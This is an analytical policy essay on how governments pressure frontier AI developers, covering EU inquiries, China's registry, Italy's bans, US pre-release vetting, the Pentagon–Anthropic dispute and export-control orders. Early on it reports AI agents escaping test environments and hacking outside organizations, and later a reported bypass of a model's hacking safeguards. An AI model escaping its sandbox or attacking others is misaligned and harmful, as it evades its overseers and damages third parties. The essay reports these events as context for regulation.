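So far the European Commission has mainly used its AI Act powers to ask questions. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers about safety, security and outside testing, and sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's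 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Several Chinese companies also received requests, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the German news agency dpa in *KI-Angriffe*.

The Commission has gone furthest with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organizations. Both companies briefed the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The AI Act's exemption for some research complicates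 the case, because the incidents happened during internal tests.

No frontier developer has lost its access to the EU under these rules. The signatories of the code adapted, at least on paper. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the law binds both companies. The EU has clearly gained information, but its larger threats are untested, and carrying them out would have consequences outside Europe. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

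### China's register of approved services

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register the service before offering the mainland public any generative AI that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models on at least 2,000 questions, many of them politically sensitive. The internet regulator's public list of registered services had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

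The 2023 rules exempt AI that a company uses internally and doesn't offer to the public, so on paper business customers are easier to reach than consumers. But the 2024 standard requires a company building a public service on someone else's model to choose a registered one. A Chinese app maker therefore can't build a public chatbot on an unregistered foreign model.

The leading American chatbots are not available in mainland China, and Chinese developers face little foreign competition there. American companies have also restricted access themselves. OpenAI blocked developers in China from using its models in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in 2025. Apple sells many iPhones in China, so it adapted, and Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use his company's AI in phones sold there.

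This gives Beijing great power over Chinese developers, which could lose their home market, but little over OpenAI, which has no revenue in China to lose. Apple has a great deal to lose there, so Beijing can influence how Apple's AI features work even though it has no such power over American AI developers.

### Italy's two suspensions

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, made the changes described above, and restored access on April 28.

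DeepSeek responded differently when the same authority asked about its data practices in January 2025. The companies behind the app answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek had little revenue to lose in Italy because its chatbot was free. The model itself also remained available, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone can download them or use a copy that another company hosts.

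Italy had more leverage over OpenAI than its own market would suggest, because it was enforcing an EU privacy law and every other member state's regulator could have done the same. In April 2023 the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. OpenAI could have seen Italy's action as a sign that regulators across the EU might follow.

### Vetting in the United States

Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that American developers need more government approvals for a new data center than for a new model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, left that unchanged. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities, under which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before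 giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that the shorter period lets companies comply without delaying a release, because the review can run alongside their other preparations. The change brought C in the compliance condition close to zero.

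By May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often provide versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that testers can look for dangerous abilities (News Ghana, *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*).

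Under the voluntary system, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials but objected to such a process becoming the norm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

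After more tests and meetings, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official replied that OpenAI didn't need permission and that the timing was entirely up to the company.

Both statements can be accurate. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, which in effect took them off the market. So even if nobody threatened OpenAI, it could see what might happen to a model that worried officials. If it feared a similar 90-day ban, it would lose less revenue on average by waiting 13 days as long as it put the chance of a ban above 13/90, or about 14 percent. This holds whatever the model earned per day, provided that waiting removed the risk.

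For those two weeks, OpenAI withheld the product from ordinary customers, which gave the chosen partners an advantage over their competitors. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* that officials could use this kind of discretion against companies they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers can't easily challenge a decision without seeing the criteria behind it.

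The day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that a testing requirement could also shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI might benefit even if the requirement had no effect on Chinese rivals, because published mandatory rules would reduce officials' discretion.

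### The FTC's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and usually acts after a product is on sale. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also reports that the agency intends to question senior executives under oath.

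The FTC can't require companies to get its approval before launching a product, but it can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and the resulting settlements can restrict products. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security in its stores for five years. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete algorithms it had trained on users' pictures. A similar order would cost a frontier developer far more.

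The FTC's demands have not kept OpenAI or Anthropic off the market, and neither company has publicly withdrawn a product because of them. Satisfying the FTC would not end the legal risk. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before the subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If a company expects the states to sue whatever it does, it has less reason to make concessions to the FTC.

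### Do users punish the government?

Critics of this lever argue that using it would do a government too much political harm. People who lose a service they rely on will blame the officials who removed it. Developers know this, so they will lower their estimate of p.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT caused immediate economic harm. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools to get around the block increased. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, shares of the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse than those of less exposed companies. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, publicly called the ban disproportionate,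 but the data protection authority, which is independent of the cabinet, kept it in place until OpenAI made changes.

Social media offers more evidence, though people use it differently from AI. TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025 under a law that Congress had passed by a wide margin. Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcing the law. In September 2025, Nepal blocked 26 platforms, and protests over the ban and corruption brought down the government within days. Brazil's Supreme Court, by contrast, blocked X for more than five weeks in 2024, until the company paid its fines and appointed a local representative.

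These cases differ in at least two ways that matter for AI. Judges, who don't face elections, made the decision in Brazil. Brazilians could also move to Bluesky and Threads, while Nepal blocked most of the large platforms at once. A government that removes one chatbot and leaves its rivals available should therefore face less anger than one that drives them all out. Removing only one would also hurt its developer more, because some customers might switch to a rival and never return.

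Public opinion may also have become more favorable to restrictions. In a recent poll cited by CBS News, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But people who support stricter rules in a poll may still object when their own assistant stops working. Suspensions will also do more damage as businesses hand more work to AI agents. A four-week suspension in 2026 would probably disrupt far more work than the one in 2023.

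### What a smaller market can demand

A rough calculation shows how much a country's size limits what it can demand. It starts from OpenAI's revenue of about $70 billion a year and assumes that each market's share of that revenue equals its share of world economic output, and that half the revenue is left after the cost of running the models. If OpenAI thinks a ban is 50 percent likely, it would pay at most half the ban's cost to avoid it.

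| Market | Share of revenue | Loss from a one-year ban | Most it can demand with a one-month ban | Most it can demand with a one-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.2% | $70m | $3m | $35m |
| Italy | 2% | $700m | $29m | $350m |
| European Union | 18% | $6.3bn | $263m | $3.2bn |

The real figures could be lower, because Americans probably account for a larger share of AI spending than of the world economy. A developer short of compute could also use the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere. But a ban costs more if customers switch to a rival permanently or other countries copy the ban.

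New Zealand could plausibly get a developer to appoint a local representative, report incidents or check users' ages at a cost of $35 million, but not to retrain a frontier model. Threatening a larger fine would not help. If New Zealand copied the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide revenue, OpenAI would leave rather than pay $2.1 billion to stay in a market that brings in $70 million a year after costs. In the EU, the same fine equals about four months of OpenAI's earnings after costs, so paying it is better than leaving.

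Small countries do better when their demands are easy to meet. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 after users had it make sexualized images of real people, and both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. Larger governments were also pressing the company over the same issue, including the European Commission, which opened an investigation that month.

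A smaller country can also copy a rule that developers already follow elsewhere. If OpenAI has written a safety report for the EU, sending it to New Zealand as well costs almost nothing, so even a threat that puts only $3 million at stake is enough. This is one way the de jure Brussels effect can work, but it leaves the smaller country dependent on the EU's choices. If the EU stops requiring the report, New Zealand would have to bear the full cost of demanding it alone.

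## Orders aimed at one company

A government can close a market to one developer and leave it open to everyone else. The United States did this to Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from military work. In June the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models, and the company shut them down for all customers.

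### The dispute over military use

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how these two limits led to a lawsuit.

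In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate AI's surveillance capabilities. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

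Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having a say in lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reports that an Anthropic executive had also raised concerns about using Claude in an overseas mission, which alarmed the department and its contractor. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

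On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, even though the first treated it as a danger. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

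### What the government barred

The government responded with four orders that differed greatly in scope. President Trump and Hegseth announced two of them on social media on February 27. Hegseth then made two formal designations, one under section 3252 of the military procurement code and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of either law had been publicly reported.

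| Order | What it barred | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | A court blocked most agencies from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's post | Any business between Anthropic and a military contractor | A court struck it down |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in national security systems | A court struck it down |
| FASCSA designation | Anthropic's products in Defense Department systems and contract work | In force |

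Hegseth's post went furthest, because its wording would have barred a company that makes jet engines for the Air Force from using Claude in its marketing office. The government later conceded that no statute authorized such a ban.

The designation that remains in force is narrower. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contractors may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the department tells them to. Whether these requirements also cover their general office work depends on the case.

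### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9 because the two designations rest on different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond first. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

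The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the FASCSA designation on September 25 by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

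The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Lin read this as covering secret attacks, but Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. FASCSA also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the D.C. Circuit held that this does not require malice. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had pressed this distinction after its loss in California.

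The courts also saw the technology differently. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about what Anthropic might build into a model before it is installed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

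That worry has some basis, since developers train models to refuse requests, and tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances. But it applies to every developer's models. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

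The two courts disagree most sharply about motive. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded the company because it had refused an essential contract term. Different statutes can't explain this disagreement, because the same officials made both designations in the same week over the same dispute.

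In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). There was no sign of a decision by early December. Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

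### What the threat achieved

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up two restrictions. Anthropic's direct contract with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, too little to put much pressure on a company of its size. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of orders would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly because other companies would stop buying from it. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the government did not rebut the one it gave.

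Suppose the loss would have been $3 billion, and Anthropic thought there was a 50 percent chance that the government would carry out its threat and the courts would allow it. Under the compliance condition, C < (p − q)(V − O), the company should then have accepted any demand that cost it less than $1.5 billion. Its refusal suggests that it valued the two restrictions at more than that or expected to win in court. Anthropic told the court that dropping the restrictions would erode its founding purpose.

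Complying might not have protected Anthropic either. The government later told the court that it feared Anthropic could secretly alter its models regardless of the contract. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have saved the company. If Anthropic had foreseen this and estimated a 40 percent chance of punishment after complying (q), the most the Pentagon could have demanded would have dropped to $300 million.

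The orders did some immediate damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the California court suspended most of the orders within a month, and Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in a funding round before June to almost $2 trillion when it went public in November.

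The Pentagon has not obtained the change it wanted. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk on November 20 and complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. His description is broader than the two restrictions in the court's account. The department can exclude Claude from its own work, but doing so does not force Anthropic to supply Claude on the department's terms.

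The threat may have worked better on companies other than its target. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and employees of other AI companies warned that the orders would discourage debate about safety. Any developer negotiating with the Pentagon can now see that officials are willing to carry out such a threat, so it will raise its estimate of the probability that they would do so again. Nobody has measured how many developers have softened their terms as a result.

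### A license for every foreign user

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing of advanced models, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two products use the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked its most powerful hacking abilities. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available to a limited group of customers.

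Commerce normally uses such letters to stop sales to particular buyers, such as a Chinese company that might use American chips to develop weapons. A broader public restriction often follows. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the June letter was unusually broad because it applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States.

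The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could not identify and block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many requests reach a model through other companies' software, where a foreign employee may use it without logging in to Anthropic's service.

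Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. A US company had reported the weakness to the government, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). These abilities can help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in software, so the concern was serious if the weakness was real and easy to use.

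Anthropic replied that the method worked only in one narrow case and would draw similar abilities from competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. Kahn (2026) reports this reply in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, along with a response from the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon.

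On June 26 Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Commerce withdrew the whole order on June 30. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records the withdrawal date.

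This is hard to call leverage over Anthropic, because the public record shows no demand beyond the license itself. If Commerce only wanted to keep the models from foreigners until someone fixed the weakness, it succeeded as soon as access stopped. If it privately asked for stronger safeguards, the shutdown gave it a great deal of leverage, since Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best models. It is unclear what, if anything, the company changed before June 30.

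The order may have had more influence on OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the same day that the Commerce Department restored access for Anthropic's partners.

### What export law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department wide authority over goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners inside it. The June letter relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the statute expressly allows it to do this by informing a single company. The other, in the department's regulations, lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia.

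The letter may have exceeded the limits of both provisions. The Act requires the government to identify emerging technologies through a process that includes public notice and comment, which is difficult to reconcile with a private letter about products that had just appeared. The military intelligence provision covers particular countries, but the order also covered people such as a nurse in Canada or a Japanese engineer living in Texas.

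Mayer Brown identifies a more basic problem, which is that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, and the model stays on Anthropic's servers. A customer with employees in Canada sued over this, but Commerce withdrew the order before the courts had much time to consider the case.

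Congress also exempted most decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions. That law was one of Anthropic's main grounds for challenging the section 3252 designation. A company challenging an export order usually has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that the department reasoned badly.

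### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a defense order it is able to fill and to put that order ahead of its other customers' orders. If Anthropic were short of chips, the government could use the Act to make it serve the military first.

It is much less clear that the Act could have removed the two restrictions. Under the implementing regulations, a company may reject an order if the buyer won't accept the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were established terms because they had been in its military usage policy from the start. It could also have argued that a Claude trained to work without them would be a new product. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" means terms such as price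 and delivery, and that it was asking for the same model under a different contract. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide the question.

The Act also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities, which might include chips or data centers. To control the civilian market this way, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in the 1950s, and most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them.

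### Seizure and compensation

President Truman tried to take over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Anthropic made a similar argument against Trump's order to federal agencies. The company won on other grounds, but Judge Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

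Even when a law permits a seizure, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry during World War II, and the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim for lost customers as well as for the building and machines. The Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can also count as property. If the government copied Claude's weights and ran the model itself, it would probably have to pay Anthropic.

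A company is less likely to receive compensation when officials only order it to stop an activity. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free miners for more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court refused compensation because the government had not taken the mines for its own use. The June directive looks more like the mine closures than the laundry case, because it stopped Anthropic from selling its models without giving them to anyone else.

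If the government had to cover a company's whole loss, V − O would shrink toward zero and the threat would give it little leverage. Officials who want to pressure a developer therefore have reason to choose a sales ban over a seizure, because the ban usually costs the government less.

### How quickly courts can help

A short-lived order can do most of its damage before a court acts, even if the order is illegal. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had challenged the June directive the day it arrived and a judge had ruled as quickly, the ruling would have come one day before Commerce withdrew the directive. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the other case.

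Courts also tend to defer to officials on national security, although Gibson Dunn (2026), a brief for 149 former judges, argues that such decisions are not exempt from ordinary review. The D.C. Circuit has not deferred consistently. In August it ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. Five weeks later it accepted a designation of Anthropic that took effect immediately, citing the urgency of the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

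### The argument from favoritism

Critics of secret orders aimed at one company worry that officials will use them to reward friends and punish opponents. Their argument has five premises:

1. An official who sends a private order to one company need not publish any criteria, so outsiders can't check whether a rival would have received the same treatment.
2. Officials sometimes have reasons to help or hurt a company that have nothing to do with safety.
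3. An order against one developer sends some of its customers to competitors.
4. Developers therefore have a reason to please officials, even where this does nothing to make their models safer.
5. The government could deal with the same risks through published rules that apply to everyone.

If all five are true, the government should not use such orders.

The record supports the claim about criteria. Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Commerce did not publish the letter. Some other decisions have the same defect, such as the community questions in the Texas data center audit, but those questions went to every large project in the queue.

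Some evidence also points to other motives. Michael and former White House adviser David Sacks had publicly attacked Anthropic before the June letter, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon wanted to make an example of the company. This does not prove that Commerce shared the Pentagon's motive. Commerce let Anthropic's partners return within two weeks, whereas the Pentagon has defended its designation for nine months.

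After the Pentagon's orders, at least one partner replaced Claude with a competing product, and developers that reach an agreement with the department can take over work that Anthropic loses. It is harder to tell how far companies respond by seeking favor, because a developer that praises the president may hope for better treatment, agree with him, or both.

Defenders of company-specific orders argue that general rules could not replace them. Commerce took eighteen months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would not enforce it, while criminals could start using a newly discovered weakness within hours. Publishing details of the weakness might also teach more people how to exploit it. If only one company has a model with a dangerous ability, even a general rule would at first apply only to that company.

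This is a good reason to let officials act quickly and keep technical details private for a while, but a weaker reason to keep the criteria secret or leave similar models alone. Commerce could send a letter the same day, test competing models within a week, and publish a general standard once the weakness is fixed. Mayer Brown suggests the department could use an existing category in its export rules for technologies it has not yet classified, so every developer would know what level of ability causes concern.

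Just Security notes that without broader AI safety rules, private orders may be the only tool Commerce has. That would explain why the June order matched the risk so poorly. An American criminal could misuse a model whose safeguards had been bypassed as easily as a foreign criminal could, but export law let Commerce restrict only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the American would have kept access.

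### Telling a safety action from retaliation

To prove retaliation in court, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

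Outsiders rarely have direct evidence of officials' motives, but they can look at how the officials acted. The table compares the Pentagon's orders with the June directive on five points.

| Evidence | Pentagon's orders | June directive |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identified a risk before acting | The risk memo came three days after the announcement | A US company reported a weakness first |
| The order matched the risk | The contractor ban went far beyond military systems | It covered allied countries but not Americans |
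| Officials treated similar companies alike | Depends on rivals' contracts | Depends on whether rivals' models had the same weakness |
| Officials behaved as if the risk was real | Michael said a new deal was "very close" a day after the designation | They restored access to defenders of critical infrastructure first |
| The company could end the order by fixing a problem | Unclear, even if it accepted the terms | Unclear, though the order lasted only 18 days |

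The argument that the government was retaliating is strongest for the two orders posted on social media. A fear that Claude might fail in battle does not explain why a housing agency had to stop using it, or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated work. Officials also changed their explanation. On March 17 Michael said Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates.

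The narrower exclusion from military systems is easier to justify on safety grounds. Even a department with no grudge might not want to rely on a supplier after arguing with it over how its product could be used. But the department could have canceled the contract and bought from another developer, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Michael, who negotiated the contract, also wrote the risk assessment, which the department's regulations for section 3252 assign to the under secretary for intelligence. An assessment by an official with no stake in the negotiations would have been more convincing.

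In a brief covered by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials say that to make a genuine decision, an agency should identify a specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and record its reasons before it acts. Judge Lin found no discussion of milder measures in the section 3252 record, only statements that none were available. An agency could fake a record of these steps, but that is harder when several offices have to contribute and the documents are dated.

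The evidence on the June directive fits both a safety motive and retaliation. The reported weakness and the early release to defenders fit the first, while the missing details and the focus on one company that officials had already attacked fit the second. The most useful new evidence would be a test of the same bypass on GPT-5.5 and other models available in June. If the bypass worked equally well on them and Commerce knew, the department would have trouble explaining why only Anthropic received a letter. If it worked only on Fable 5, singling out Anthropic would look reasonable, even if some officials were glad to do it.

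The equivalent evidence about the Pentagon's orders is OpenAI's contract. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed as theater. If that contract lets OpenAI refuse the same two uses, the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic can't have been mainly about the restrictions. If OpenAI accepted all lawful uses with no way to refuse, the Pentagon can say it treated the two suppliers differently because they offered different terms.

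## Where companies and data centers are, and whether they can leave

A developer can escape a government's leverage only if it can move what it needs out of that government's reach. Its headquarters, staff, data centers and customers may all be in different countries. Google DeepMind, for example, has its head office in London, but its parent company is in California, Google runs data centers on several continents, and people use its models almost everywhere.

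| Location | What the government there gains | What it can threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Corporate taxes and authority over the whole company | Orders to executives, frozen assets |
| Staff | Income taxes and expertise | Refused visas, prosecution |
| Data centers | Property taxes and physical control of the chips | Loss of power or permits, seizure |
| Customers | A say in how the product works | Fines and bans |

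Moving one of the four leaves the others exposed. If Anthropic moved its head office to Toronto, Indiana could still cut the power to the New Carlisle campus, and the US government could still fine the company over its American customers. Anthropic might also lose privileges, such as the November 2026 chip rule's licensing exemption for companies with American headquarters.

### The obsolescing bargain

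Before a company builds a data center, it can choose among host governments, and they may offer it good terms. Once the data center is built, the company can't move it, so the host can demand more. The economist Raymond Vernon described this "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). In the compliance condition, C < p(V − O), construction lowers O, the value of the company's outside option, because leaving now means abandoning a building it has paid for.

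The model became popular as an explanation for the nationalizations of the 1970s, when developing countries took over many foreign mines and other resource businesses. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews how well it has held up. Even in mining, the outcome depended on what the company had done beforehand. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad, and it got nearly full compensation. Its competitor Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing.

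The evidence is much weaker outside natural resources. Factories are smaller and easier to move than mines, and a host government has a reason to treat a manufacturer well if it wants the company's next technology. The Mexican government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they first wanted to enter the market. The carmakers' position improved once they had local suppliers and partners.

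A host may also want to limit its own power, because companies that expect worse terms later won't invest. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal) points to investment treaties that restrict a host's ability to change a deal. These treaties protect only foreign investors, so they would not help an American developer in a dispute with the US government.

### Buildings that stay and chips that age

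The owner of a data center can move some of it but not all of it. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power typically costs $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. If the hardware loses its value evenly over five years and the rest over twenty, the owner would lose the amounts in the table by leaving, not counting moving costs or lost revenue.

| Years after opening | Value of hardware | Value of the rest | Loss if everything stays behind | Loss if the hardware can move |
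|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30bn | $14bn | $44bn | $14bn |
| 2 | $18bn | $12.6bn | $30.6bn | $12.6bn |
| 4 | $6bn | $11.2bn | $17.2bn | $11.2bn |

If the owner thinks the host is 50 percent likely to carry out a threat to close the site, the host can demand up to $22 billion on opening day when the chips are stuck there. That limit falls to $7 billion if the owner can take the chips away.

In practice the chips are hard to move because they need another building with power. A developer that starts looking for one in the United States typically waits two years, which is 40 percent of the hardware's life in this example. Only a company with a spare site can therefore credibly threaten to move. Moving the chips abroad may also require an export license.

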